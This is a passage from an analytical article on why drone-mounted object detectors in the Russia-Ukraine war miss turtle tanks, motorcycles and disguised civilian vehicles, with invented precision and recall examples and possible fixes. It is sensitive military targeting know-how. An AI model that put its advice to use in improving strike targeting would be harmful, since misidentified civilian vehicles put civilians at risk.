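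Some vehicles have mine rollers or ploughs, which give the front end a distinctive shape. Track marks also remain, but they don't show what made them. A vehicle's position in a column can help identify it, because turtle tanks often went first, but in a column filmed on 27 April 2024, four infantry fighting vehicles with sheet-metal shells followed a tank that had only a cage.

Heat may aid recognition if the engine has been running, though the shell can block a direct view of the engine deck. Thermal footage from Ukraine's 33rd Mechanized Brigade in May 2024 showed the shell's profile and apparently a mine plough, but the low definition made the construction hard to analyse. Combining sensors could add cues. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* uses 3,726 sets of infrared, polarisation and multispectral images because each type of camera picks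 up something the others miss. Its five target types include metal and plastic tanks but no turtle tanks.

### One class or two

The obvious label for a turtle tank in training images is "tank", since for most purposes that is what the vehicle is. The class then contains two very different appearances, which a neural network can learn because it does not have to average them into one shape. However, if only 20 of 1,000 labelled tanks have shells, the network can reduce its loss a good deal by doing slightly better on the other 980 and learning little about the 20. Because turtle tanks look like sheds, the network may also start to classify some real sheds as tanks, which would lower precision.

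A separate "shelled tank" class makes the difference explicit, but it starts with only those 20 examples unless the developer adds synthetic ones. Anyone who only wants to count tanks also has to merge the class back into "tank". The table shows an invented test of such a detector on 1,000 tanks.

| Actual vehicle | Reported as tank | Reported as shelled tank | Missed or given another class |
|---|---|---|---|
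| 980 ordinary tanks | 828 | 5 | 147 |
| 20 shelled tanks | 4 | 8 | 8 |

If a shelled tank counts as found only when it is labeled as shelled, the detector finds 8 of the 20, a recall of 0.40. It labels 13 tanks as shelled, but five of those are ordinary tanks, so precision for the new class is 8/13, or 0.62. If the two classes are merged, mistaking one kind of tank for the other no longer counts as an error. Recall on shelled tanks then rises to 12/20, or 0.60, and the detector finds 845 of all 1,000 tanks.

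Merging the "tank" and "shelled tank" counts can also create errors. Many detectors remove overlapping boxes only when they have the same class, so one vehicle may keep a box for each class and be counted twice. Shelled BMPs and MT-LBs can also inflate the tank total if annotators cannot see what is under the shell. For example, if 5 of 20 shelled vehicles are not tanks, adding all 20 makes the total five too high.

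Research has not established a general rule for how broad labels should be. *On Label Granularity and Object Localization* (2022) found that performance on one dataset dropped when labels became too coarse, while coarser labels brought no apparent benefit on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The models learned to locate objects without bounding boxes in their training data, so the result applies only loosely to military detectors.

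Hierarchical labels avoid some of the choice. *Hierarchical Fine-Grained Aerial Object Detection* (2026) organises 106 ship models into a hierarchy, so that an Arleigh Burke is also a destroyer and a surface combatant. A turtle tank could likewise be labelled a vehicle, an armoured vehicle, a tank and a shelled tank, and a system could stop at the most specific level it can support. The paper covers ships and aircraft, and it is unclear whether the approach would work on a few dozen blurred pictures of improvised armour.

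A compromise that takes less work is to train with the single label "tank" and mark turtle tanks separately in the test set. This keeps the detector's output simple and still lets the developer measure how well it detects turtle tanks.

### What an average hides

Without that extra mark, the overall score barely shows whether a detector can find shelled tanks. In the invented test, a detector that missed all 20 shelled tanks would have an overall recall of 0.833, and one that found all 20 would have 0.853. The difference is only two points, and chance alone moves a score based on 1,000 tanks by about one point in either direction.

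Medical researchers have measured this problem in real systems and call it hidden stratification: a class contains unlabelled subgroups, and the model does badly on some of them. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) treats it as a general problem in image classification.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports results for a model that looked for hip fractures in X-rays. After a radiologist on the team added finer labels to the test data, the model's recall was found to be 0.981 overall but 0.900 on subtle fractures, which made up 6% of the cases. The model therefore missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general.

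In a second, more worrying example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs scored 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking of sick patients above healthy ones. It scored 0.94 on patients who had a chest drain and 0.77 on those who did not. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did worst on untreated patients, who were in the most danger. The overall score still looked good because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. A tank detector that relied heavily on barrels could fail in a similar way, though nobody has shown that Ukrainian detectors do.

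A model can still do well on rare cases. In a third dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, only 11% of the abnormal cases showed metal hardware such as implants, yet the model scored 0.98 on those cases and 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe hardware as easy to detect. A turtle tank is also conspicuous, so a detector might learn to recognise it from fairly few labelled examples. Detection would then be worst in the first weeks after a new design appears, before annotators have labelled enough images of it.

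Developers can look for weak subgroups without knowing in advance what they are. A person can go through the model's errors and look for a pattern, which is how the radiologist noticed the missing drains. Alternatively, an algorithm can group the test images by the patterns the network extracts from them, and developers can compare error rates between groups. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. The same method did not separate the subgroups well on the bone and joint X-rays. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) extends this idea by using such groups in further training. All of these methods need the turtle tanks to be in the test set with the right label. If the annotators also mistook them for sheds, analyzing the errors will not reveal the missed tanks.

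Developers have reason not to ignore poor detection of turtle tanks, even when there are few of them, because they often mattered more than other vehicles. They cleared mines, carried infantry and drew fire at the front of a column. When the first one appeared, The War Zone noted that a mine-clearer at the front would be the top target for enemy drones. An assault on 23 October 2025 had four heavy vehicles and two dozen light ones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s killer drones just hit a wall* (2025). A detector that found 85% of other vehicles but always missed turtle tanks would still have had an overall recall of 0.82 if one of those 28 vehicles had been a turtle tank.

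Such a miss may matter little when the detector is used for alerts. A detector that misses the lead tank will probably flag something behind it, and a person who opens the video will see what looks like a shed moving down the road. The turtle tank's slow pace also gives people more time to notice it. The extra video may not help the detector, because if it doesn't recognize the outline in one frame, it is likely to miss it in the next.

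A drone that searches for its own target has no such backup. It could pass over the vehicle clearing the mines and attack a truck behind it, and the detector's log would record a successful detection.

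## Motorcycles and buggies

Turtle tanks are rare and look unlike anything else on the battlefield, but ordinary, unmodified motorcycles also caused trouble for Ukrainian detectors. From 2024, Russian forces increasingly used motorcycles, quad bikes and buggies (light, open vehicles with a tubular frame) to carry soldiers into attacks. All of them are small in drone video, and a detector built to find armour may never have learned to recognise them.

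### From supply runs to assaults

Both armies were using motorcycles and buggies near the front by early 2024, according to Kyiv Post. Ukrainian troops used them to carry supplies, soldiers and weapons in rear areas, while Russian units also rode them into attacks. In May, Ukraine's 79th Air Assault Brigade described an attack near Novomykhailivka, in the Donetsk region, in which motorcyclists accompanied a tank and two armoured personnel carriers. Ukrainian FPV drones destroyed eight of the motorcycles. Some Russian troops then added cages and tarpaulins to their vehicles, which slowed them and blocked the riders' view.

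The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) dates the regular use of motorcycles and quad bikes in mechanised assaults to late autumn 2024, when Russian commanders were holding back armour along the whole front, as Kyiv Post reported. On 26 April 2025, Russia's defence ministry released footage of groups of two or three soldiers practising attack and defence on motorcycles. ISW took this as a sign that the army was writing a doctrine for motorcycle use, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia training to integrate motorcycles into summer offensive in Ukraine, ISW says* (2025).

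In an ISW assessment that June, Evans, Harvey and colleagues (2025) cited a description of the tactics by Frontelligence Insight, a Ukrainian open-source intelligence group. A squad had six to eight motorcycles with one or two soldiers on each, two to four portable jammers and a drone detector. A Ukrainian soldier reported that the riders had mostly stopped using roads and now crossed open fields to get around barriers. They were also relying less on armoured escorts.

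Russian troops use motorcycles and buggies mainly for their speed, because drones watch the front constantly and slow vehicles are easy targets. Russia was also losing combat vehicles much faster than its factories and depots could replace them, according to Trench Art's *Scooters, Bikes, Cars and Golf Carts*. The effectiveness of motorcycles is less clear. Euromaidan Press' *ISW: Russia includes new military training focus* (2025) cites a former instructor of Russia's Storm Z assault units, who said that motorcycle attacks leave more dead for each wounded soldier than ordinary infantry attacks. According to ISW, motorcycles only marginally improve soldiers' ability to cross contested ground and evade drones. A guest commentary for RUSI, a London defence think tank, argues that they cannot replace well-supported armoured formations.

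Russia planned to equip more than half of its infantry with motorcycles, quad bikes and buggies, according to internal Russian documents cited by Frontelligence Insight. Euromaidan Press mentions an unconfirmed target of 200,000 motorcycles for 2025 alone. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia reshapes forces for positional warfare* (2026) reports far lower figures from the Ukrainian military observer Kostyantyn Mashovets, who in January 2026 expected assault units to receive more than 2,600 light vehicles from reserves and about 4,200 from industry in the first quarter.

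Russian motorcycle attacks were intermittent in 2026. Online.ua's *Ukrainian soldiers repelled a Russian motorcycle assault in the Pokrovsky direction* describes an attack on Hryshyne with 13 motorcycles as the first such attack in that sector for three months. Censor.NET's *Russia is storming Kramatorsk sector with motorcycles and armoured vehicles* reports that Russian soldiers near Kramatorsk pulled motorcycles towards the front by hand, then attacked in groups of ten with three to five armoured vehicles, though most of the infantry there still walked. In July, a fuel shortage restricted one Russian regiment's use of motorcycles, quad bikes and cars near Kupiansk, according to a Ukrainian brigade spokesperson cited in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 22, 2026*.

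That same month, a Ukrainian brigade near Dobropillia expected quad bikes and motorcycles to become one of the main means of assault in its area, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is massing for Dobropillia again using quad bikes and motorcycles* (2026). UA.News' *Ukrainian Armed Forces Repelled Russian Mechanized Assaults in Zaporizhzhia* (2026) reported that Russian troops were still attacking with armour, motorcycles and quad bikes together in late November. But most attacks along the front were still carried out by a few men on foot.

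### How large the change was

The clearest numbers come from individual assaults. Charter97, a Belarusian news site, relays a Ukrainian brigade's claims from Vuhledar in summer 2024. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment* (2025) lists the vehicles in an attack near Siversk. NV's *Десятки единиц бронетехники в бою* (2025) gives losses for an attack near Shakhove, and Frontliner's *Ukrainian pilots repel Russian mechanized assault* (2026) gives losses for another attack there the following year.

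| Assault | What the source counts | Armour | Light vehicles | Other | Light share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vuhledar, summer 2024 | Hit | 50 | 19 motorcycles | 0 | 28% |
| Siversk, July 2025 | Used | 16 | 41 motorcycles, 2 buggies | 12 civilian vehicles | 61% |
| Shakhove, 9 October 2025 | Damaged or destroyed | 19 | 41 motorcycles | 0 | 68% |
| Shakhove, 22 July 2026 | Destroyed | 13 | 47, types not given | 2 rocket launchers | 76% |

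The figures show that motorcycles could outnumber armour even in an attack built around tanks. The rising percentages do not establish a trend for the whole front, because these attacks were unusually large, the numbers come from Ukrainian units, and the last row may include cars.

Figures for the whole front are harder to interpret. Trench Art put unarmoured vehicles at 90% of Russian vehicle losses in about May 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, but its category includes vans, trucks and buses, and it does not identify who counted the losses. Ukraine's defence minister reported 62,000 video-confirmed drone hits on light vehicles and 29,000 on heavy ones in 2025, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov on results of Drone Army. Bonus* (2026). Light vehicles took 68% of these hits, but their share of the vehicles destroyed was probably higher, because a tank can usually survive more hits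 than a motorcycle.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Total russian combat losses in Ukraine as of August 25, 2026* lists 448 "vehicles and fuel tanks", nine armoured fighting vehicles and no tanks lost in a day. It has no separate line for motorcycles and does not specify whether "vehicles and fuel tanks" includes them.

All of these sources except the Siversk list are also biased because they count only vehicles that Ukrainian forces hit, which leaves out any motorcycle that nobody noticed. If motorcycles are harder to find than tanks, their share of the vehicles in use is higher than their share of the losses.

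### A familiar object that became common

Motorcycles became far more common among the targets but hardly changed in appearance, which makes this a frequency shift. The caged and tarpaulin-covered motorcycles of 2024 are an exception. Kyiv Post described one as a bright green square that stood out on a dirt road, but a detector trained on ordinary motorcycles might not have recognised it.

Many detectors had probably never learned to recognise ordinary motorcycles either. The class list reported for Ukraine's ZIR kit in 2024 did not include them. *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums* (Shuvo, Panth and colleagues, 2026) uses an academic dataset of 1,700 drone pictures with seven classes: artillery, missile, radar, multiple rocket launcher, soldier, tank and vehicle. An annotator could label a motorcycle as a vehicle, label only the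 rider as a soldier, or leave both unlabelled. In the last case, training teaches the network to treat motorcycles as background.

The gap is odd because the free models that developers start from often include a motorcycle class. Developers can download YOLOv8 already trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with 80 classes, including motorcycle. When they fine-tune it for a military class list, the new classes replace the old ones, and the model can no longer detect motorcycles. Its early layers may still respond to wheels and handlebars, which would make the class quicker to relearn, but COCO mostly shows motorcycles from the side at close range. VisDrone, which also has a motorbike class, better matches a drone's view.

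If a detector had no class for motorcycles or buggies and missed them all, but found 85% of the armour and civilian vehicles in the Siversk attack, it would find about 24 of the 71 vehicles, an overall recall of 0.34. In an attack by the 28 armoured and civilian vehicles alone, its recall would be 0.85. A detector with a class for infantry may still report a motorcycle's rider as a person. An analyst would then get an alert, but it would not show that the soldier is travelling at 60 km/h.

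A detector's precision also depends on how often motorcycles appear. Suppose a detector with a motorcycle class finds 60% of the motorcycles and raises 20 false alarms a day. On a day with 100 motorcycles, it reports 60 real ones and 20 false ones, so its precision is 0.75. On a day with five, it reports three real ones and the same 20 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.13. A threshold that worked during a July offensive could therefore produce mostly false alarms during a fuel shortage. Since the number of motorcycle attacks varies by month and by sector, no single threshold is likely to suit the whole front.

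Changes in tactics can also remove a useful cue. If a network has learned to associate vehicles with roads, riders who cross open fields do not fit that pattern.

### Twenty-eight pixels by ten

Training examples do not help much if the object covers too few pixels. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a camera pointing straight down records a frame 3,840 pixels wide that covers 300 metres of ground, so each pixel spans about 8 centimetres. A tank hull 7 metres long and 3.6 metres wide covers about 90 × 46 pixels, about 14 times the area of a motorcycle 2.2 metres long and 0.8 metres wide, which covers about 28 × 10.

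Many detectors shrink the frame before they process it. Shuvo and colleagues, for example, scaled their pictures to 640 × 640 pixels. Shrinking a frame from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 cuts its width and height by five sixths, which leaves the hull about 15 × 8 pixels and the motorcycle about 5 × 2. At that size, the network may lack the detail that would let a person watching the original video see a rider on a machine.

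YOLOv8's design adds to the difficulty. It makes predictions on several grids, and the finest grid in the standard version has one cell for every 8 × 8 input pixels. In the shrunken frame, each cell covers a square of ground 3.75 metres wide, so the motorcycle fills about an eighth of a cell, and two riders side by side can fall into the same one.

Small boxes are also harder to score well on. Tests usually count a detection as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half of the total area they cover together. If the predicted box for the hull is one pixel too far to the side, this ratio is 105/135, or 0.78, and the detection counts. The same error for the motorcycle gives 5/15, or 0.33, which is a miss. The error is only 47 centimetres on the ground, which would not matter to an analyst. Published scores can therefore make a detector look worse on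 small objects than it would be in use.

One fix is to shrink the frame less. Another is tiling, where the software cuts the full-resolution frame into overlapping squares, runs the detector on each and merges the results. The overlap must be wider than the largest object, or a vehicle on a seam will appear only in pieces. Tiles of 640 × 640 pixels that overlap by 128 pixels cover a 3,840 × 2,160 frame in eight columns and four rows.

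| What the network receives | Tank hull, pixels | Motorcycle, pixels | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame shrunk to fit 640 × 640 | 15 × 8 | 5 × 2 | 1 |
| Frame shrunk to fit 1,280 × 1,280 | 30 × 15 | 9 × 3 | 4 |
| 32 full-resolution tiles of 640 × 640 | 90 × 46 | 28 × 10 | 32 |

In tests by Shuvo and colleagues, a small version of YOLOv11, a later model in the YOLO family, took between 8.6 and 10.1 milliseconds per picture. At 10 milliseconds, it could process 100 shrunken frames a second but only about three tiled ones, unless the computer handled several tiles at once. Video usually arrives at 25 or 30 frames a second. A server that receives streams from many drones might manage tiling by checking only some of the frames. The small computer on an FPV drone has much less spare processing power.

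Tiling also creates more chances for error. If the detector raises one false alarm per 100 tiles, it averages about one every three frames, or one a second at three frames a second. Comparing frames first and running the detector at full resolution only where something has moved takes less computation. Flying lower or zooming in also helps. A view 100 metres wide instead of 300 gives the motorcycle 14 × 5 pixels even after the image is shrunk, but it shows only a ninth of the ground.

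Experiments give limited evidence of how much small size reduces detection accuracy. Shuvo and colleagues report a mean average precision between 0.60 and 0.70 in different simulated conditions, but this is averaged over all seven classes, so a good score on tanks may offset a poor one on soldiers. The search-and-rescue detector whose recall fell from 0.62 to 0.14 between its two coarsest bands of resolution is a closer comparison, since a rider is not much bigger than a hiker. Its results suggest that a modest increase in camera altitude could take a motorcycle from hard to detect to almost undetectable, though a machine and its shadow give the network somewhat more to detect than a person does.

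### One box or two

Annotators also have to decide whether to label a soldier on a motorcycle as one object or two. From above, the rider hides the middle of the motorcycle, so their bounding boxes overlap almost completely. The public dataset COCO labels people and motorcycles separately, while KITTI, a public dataset of street scenes for self-driving car research, has a single "cyclist" class for a person on a bicycle.

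Separate labels for soldiers and motorcycles let a developer reuse existing pictures of people and count soldiers and machines separately. They also help distinguish abandoned motorcycles, which are rarely worth attacking with a drone, from ridden ones. But they require detail that the picture may not contain. A squad of eight motorcycles with two soldiers on each would need 24 boxes, 16 of them for people who cover only a few pixels each. If annotators can tell the riders apart in some frames and not in others, they will label the same squad inconsistently.

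A combined "motorcycle with rider" label gives the network a larger object and one box per machine. It suits a system that has to warn of an attack, but it leaves the number of soldiers uncertain, because eight boxes could mean eight to 16 people. When a rider dismounts, the single object becomes a motorcycle and a person within a second, and the tracking software has to handle the split.

Whichever rule a developer chooses, someone also has to apply it to the old footage. If earlier annotators boxed only the rider, the new model will be penalised on those frames for detecting the motorcycle. Quad bikes and buggies cause fewer such problems because more of the vehicle stays visible around the people, but a cage or roof on a buggy can hide its passengers completely.

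### Speed, dust and bad light

A fast motorcycle is harder to follow than a slow tank, but its motion causes little blur in daylight. At 60 km/h, it covers 16.7 metres a second. With a normal daylight exposure of a thousandth of a second, it moves about 1.7 centimetres, far less than one pixel in the example above. At dusk, a camera may need an exposure of a thirtieth of a second, during which the motorcycle moves 56 centimetres, a quarter of its length, and smears across seven pixels.

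Russian forces often attack in these conditions, though ISW attributes this to the difficulty of flying drones at all in bad weather. The large assaults of October 2025 took place in rain, cloud or fog, according to NV. In October 2026, a Ukrainian brigade near Pokrovsk reported the year's biggest assault in its area, carried out with motorcycles and other vehicles at dawn and in poor visibility, according to Channel 24's *Россия провела самый масштабный штурм в 2026 году* (2026). A detector may therefore have to recognise its rarest class of vehicle in its poorest images.

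Shuvo and colleagues tried to measure the effect of poor visibility by adding mild blur, fog and contrast changes to their pictures. They trained a separate model for each version of the pictures and give no result for the original colour ones. Recall was lower on the degraded pictures than on plain greyscale ones (0.56 against 0.67), but mean average precision was higher (0.69 against 0.60). Their simulated thermal pictures were greyscale pictures with new colours and stronger contrast, yet these scored 0.68. Since recolouring adds no information about the scene, gaps of this size may reflect chance variation in training more than the difficulty of the pictures.

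A motorcycle crossing a dry field may raise a dust plume many times its own length. The plume can hide the motorcycle completely, but it also makes it easier to notice, because a person will immediately look at the front of the plume. Software that measures movement can also locate the front, but a detector that identifies motorcycles in single frames may find only the first rider in a line, because dust covers those behind.

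Speed causes more trouble when the software tracks a motorcycle from one frame to the next. Simple trackers treat two boxes as the same object if they overlap. At 25 frames a second, the motorcycle moves about nine pixels between frames, so its 28-pixel boxes still overlap. If tiling has cut the rate to three frames a second, the motorcycle moves 71 pixels and the boxes no longer touch. At that rate, a tank travelling at 20 km/h moves only 24 pixels between frames, so its 90-pixel boxes still overlap.

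Most trackers therefore also use an object's recent speed and direction to predict where it will be. This works for a rider who crosses a field in a straight line but fails when he swerves to avoid a drone, as Russian training courses now teach riders to do. The tracker may then lose track of the motorcycle and count it again as a new one.

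## Civilian cars and vans in military use

Russian forces have used ordinary cars, vans and light trucks both to attack and to move supplies. A detector can find such a vehicle easily and still have no way to tell whether it is military. A motorcycle crossing a field towards Ukrainian trenches is almost certainly carrying a soldier, but a white van on a highway 100 kilometres behind the front looks the same from above whether it is carrying fuel for a Russian brigade or delivering bread.

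### From assault cars to milk trucks

In October 2024, Russian infantry tried to storm Ukrainian positions in Zhigulis, Soviet-era saloon cars. They had cut off the roofs, removed the doors and welded on an anti-drone grille with a camouflage net, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Use Modified Niva SUVs in Failed Assault*. The same article describes a later failed assault in Nivas, small off-road cars that the troops had turned into pickups by removing the doors and the rear of the roof.

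Russian forces began using more unarmoured civilian vehicles in assaults in late autumn 2024, according to the ISW assessment *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update May 7, 2025* (Evans, Trach and colleagues, 2025). The drone strikes and armour losses that led Russian troops to use motorcycles probably led them to use cars too. Ukrainian forces reportedly destroyed or damaged more than 3,000 tanks and almost 9,000 other armoured vehicles in 2024.

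By March 2025, Russian troops were also attacking in Bukhankas, boxy Soviet vans, especially towards Pokrovsk. Euromaidan Press' *Russia resorts to Soviet civilian vehicles as Ukraine decimates Russian armor* compares riding in one to driving a petrol bomb, because the fuel compartment is exposed. The GAZ-69, an off-road vehicle from 1952, also appeared near the front, at least once with anti-drone screens, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). Trench Art's *How to Fight a War from a Crappy Compact Car* describes a skirmish south of Pokrovsk in which five soldiers rode in a Lada with no doors and the back of the cab cut off so that they could jump out quickly.

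In April 2025, Russian forces attacked near Bahatyr, in the Donetsk region, with 18 motorcycles and ten civilian vehicles fitted with anti-drone protection. Ukrainian forces reported destroying 15 of the motorcycles and nine of the vehicles, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia starts using civilian cars with extensive anti-drone protection in Donetsk Oblast* (2025).

Assaults in cars may have become less common later in 2025. That September, a Ukrainian military spokesperson described attacks by a few soldiers, or even one, across a 20-kilometre-deep "kill zone" watched by drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *No tanks, lone soldiers*.

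Civilian vehicles have become more important for supply. In early April 2026, Ukraine began a campaign against Russian supply trucks, using drones that can reach roads up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (2026). By June, Russian forces were repainting Ural army trucks in civilian colours and carrying fuel in water and milk tankers, according to Ukraine's National Resistance Center, cited by the Ukrainian news site Inshe TV.

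ATESH, a Ukrainian underground network, claimed that month to have a source inside Russia's Dnepr group of forces. The source described an order to move fuel to the front in ambulances, post vans, bread trucks and confiscated cars, in containers of 20 to 1,000 litres. CNN Portugal's *Ambulâncias, carrinhas dos correios ou carrinhas de pão* (2026) reported that drivers had to wear civilian clothes to make them harder to identify from the air. In July, Channel 24 reported that Russian forces were hiding fuel tanks inside ordinary grain trucks, again citing the National Resistance Center and the underground.

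These claims all come from the Ukrainian side. Ukrainian drone commanders gave Reuters a similar account in July, saying that water tankers had burned when hit because they were carrying petrol. But Reuters could not verify the tactics, according to Hindustan Times' *Russia tries to jam Musk's Starlink systems to counter Ukrainian drones*.

### What the loss counts leave out

The public loss counts do not show how many civilian cars Russia uses. Oryx (2022), a project that lists only losses confirmed by photographs or video, excludes civilian vehicles. Ukraine's General Staff does not list them or motorcycles separately.

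IStories' *The Russian Army is Losing Way Less Equipment Now. What’s the Reason?* (2025) cites Oryx data showing that Russia lost about half as many vehicles in summer 2025 as in each of the previous three summers. By contrast, Ukraine's General Staff claimed 32,681 vehicles destroyed or damaged between January and 24 October 2025, more than in the previous three years combined, according to the Ministry of Defence's *russian army suffers record losses in military vehicles* (2025). Oryx's exclusion of civilian vehicles, strikes without published footage, or Ukrainian overcounting could each explain part of the gap. Mukhina's *Ukraine has wrecked more than 100,000 Russian vehicles by hitting the roads* (2026) gives an even higher total but does not clarify the civilian share.

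Estimates of that share also vary. In March 2025, the Forbes correspondent David Axe put armoured trucks and civilian vehicles at about 70% of Russian vehicle losses, according to Euromaidan Press (2025). He added that the number of wrecked tanks and fighting vehicles was still rising, so civilian vehicles were adding to the armour rather than replacing it. That changed in the summer, when Oryx recorded 83 Russian tank losses, down from 268 a year earlier. In spring 2025, Trench Art wrote more cautiously about vehicles in use rather than losses, saying that unarmoured civilian vehicles made up "perhaps even a majority" of battlefield transport.

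### Why more pictures do not help

The assault cars are easier for a detector. A sawn-off roof or welded grille changes a car's appearance but also marks it as military, so labelled pictures of such cars would help. A milk truck full of diesel has no such mark, since a visible change would defeat its purpose. The same picture can now call for a different label, which is a meaning shift. Repainted Urals are somewhere in between, because the paint changes how an army truck looks and also makes every white Ural more suspect, including those that belong to civilian firms.

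Suppose that 5 of every 100 identical white vans on a road carry military supplies and that the annotators somehow know which ones. The network then sees the same image with two different labels, but it can give that image only one score, *p*, for "military". With a common loss function, its average penalty is

−[0.05 ln *p* + 0.95 ln(1 − *p*)]

which is lowest at *p* = 0.05. The best possible network therefore gives every van a score of 0.05. That is the right proportion, but it does not help anyone pick out the five. Training on 100,000 pictures instead of 100 makes the estimate of 5% more precise, and the vans remain just as hard to tell apart.

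Annotators rarely know what is inside a van. They can sometimes find out after a strike, as with the burning water tankers, but labels gathered this way cover only vehicles that someone already suspected. A model trained on them may learn what made operators suspicious instead of what distinguishes military vehicles.

Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a model trained on military buses should not also identify school buses as military. Developers usually want a model to generalise, for example from bare tanks to caged ones. But military and school buses share a long roof, a row of windows and a similar size, so these features must not count as evidence of military use. The model has to rely on differences such as green paint, which the developer can encourage by including many school buses, labelled as civilian, in the training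 data.

In October 2026, UA.News' *Russian troops are using school buses and ambulances to transport soldiers* reported a claim by the rights group Prava Sprava that Russian forces were converting buses, including school buses, for drone operators. If so, a model trained as De Cubber recommends would ignore converted school buses along with ordinary ones, at least when the conversion is not visible from outside. Training it to report all school buses would instead cause false alarms for ordinary ones.

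A safer design separates the type of vehicle from its use. The detector labels a vehicle "bus" or "car", which is visible in the image, and a later stage or a person estimates whether the vehicle is military. The two tasks also need separate tests. A detector that finds 950 of 1,000 cars has a recall of 0.95 for the class "car", but that score does not measure how well the system picks out military ones.

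### False alarms on a busy road

Suppose a recognition system can use some visible differences between military and civilian cars, such as missing doors, a cage or a load of ammunition boxes. Of 1,000 cars on a road, 50 are military. The system correctly identifies 80% of these, or 40 cars, and misses ten. It also wrongly identifies 5% of the 950 civilian cars as military, which adds about 48 false detections. Its precision is therefore about 46%, meaning that more than half of the cars it identifies as military are civilian.

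The 5% false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because it applies to 19 times as many cars as the recall does. Even with the same recall and false-alarm rate everywhere, the system's precision would depend heavily on the traffic, as these invented cases of 1,000 cars each show.

| Traffic | Military cars | Civilian cars | True reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway far from the front | 5 | 995 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
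| Supply road | 50 | 950 | 40 | 48 | 46% |
| Road close to the front | 500 | 500 | 400 | 25 | 94% |
| Front-line track | 950 | 50 | 760 | 3 | over 99% |

About 95% of the cars on the front-line track are military, so a program that labelled every car there as military, without examining any of them, would have a precision of 95%. A developer who tested the system only on front-line footage could therefore wrongly conclude that it had learned to recognise military cars, when its precision came mostly from the lack of civilian ones.

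The same system would perform much worse on the supply roads that Ukraine now attacks. Civilian and military vehicles share these roads, according to RFE/RL. To reach 90% precision on the hypothetical supply road without losing recall, the system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to less than 0.5%. Raising the confidence threshold would reduce false alarms, but the system would also miss more military cars, starting with those that look most like civilian ones.

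### Location, movement and other clues

Since the image alone may not settle the matter, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. Where a car goes is one source. Suppose that 60% of the military cars on the supply road turn off towards a known depot, while only 3% of civilian cars do. If the system reports only suspicious-looking cars that also turn off, it keeps 24 of its 40 true reports and only one or two of its 48 false ones. Precision rises to 94%, but recall falls from 0.80 to 0.48. (This assumes that a car's appearance and its route are unrelated within each group, which may not be true.)

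If the main road closes, residents may start using the same turning, so that 20% of civilian cars take it. The system would still make 24 true reports, but it would now make between nine and ten false ones, and precision would drop to 72% even though the cars and the detector are the same. An operator who still trusts the old figure would make many more mistakes than expected.

Routes in occupied Ukraine have changed similarly. According to Charter97, ISW cited a report in June 2026 that Russian troops had left the M-14 highway between Mariupol and Berdiansk for small roads near the coast. After such a change, a system that associated military traffic with the highway would search the wrong roads, and any learned assumption that small roads carry mostly residents would become less reliable.

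Civilian traffic also changed. The Russian-installed head of the Luhansk region banned commercial passenger vehicles from part of the M-04 that month, and ISW reports that occupation officials also restricted the M-14. A couple near Debaltseve told the news agency AFP that they drove less because of the strikes, according to the Lithuanian paper Kauno diena's *Analitikai*. If half the civilian cars left the hypothetical supply road, the original system's precision would rise from 46% to 63% without any improvement in the model, and it would fall again when the cars returned.

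A vehicle's direction and time of travel are weaker clues. A loaded van heading for the front is more suspicious than one driving away, but people who live near the front also drive home, and vans deliver bread to them. Night driving may point to military use where few residents go out after dark, but civilians may also drive at night if drones make the roads dangerous by day.

The vehicles travelling with a car can be more informative than its appearance. IStories describes a common form of assault in which one armoured vehicle leads troops in buggies or civilian cars or on motorcycles. Kyiv Post reported that 13 armoured vehicles attacked near Chasiv Yar in April 2025 with several civilian vehicles and motorcycles. An ordinary-looking Lada behind an infantry fighting vehicle is almost certainly military. Ukrainian commanders told Reuters that small convoys of fuel tankers on supply roads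 travel with pickups that carry machine guns. Grouping does not help identify a tanker that travels alone, and civilian cars stuck behind a military truck can look like part of its convoy.

Software can also identify objects by their movement. According to a research project on AI-resistant camouflage at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, some detection tools recognise people by their gait and distinguish drones from birds by how they move. The project plans to look for weaknesses in such tools, since movement can also be disguised. If a van in military use stops at shops and keeps to the speed of the traffic, its movement does little to distinguish it from civilian vans.

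Markings are easy to change. RFE/RL lists forest-green paint and the "Z" symbol of the Russian invasion as obvious cues for a recognition model, but a coat of white paint removes both. The model may also learn that white trucks are civilian and then miss those that Russian crews have repainted.

People can add information that a camera can't provide, such as an intercepted call or a report from someone at a fuel depot. Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. But an operator with only the drone's video sees the same roof as the detector, and may put too much trust in the detector's bounding box. Specific tips are more useful than general ones. A report that diesel travels in milk trucks makes every milk truck more suspicious, while a report that one left a particular depot at six in the morning can identify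 the truck if the drone keeps it in view.

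## Tyres on aircraft and striped paint on trucks

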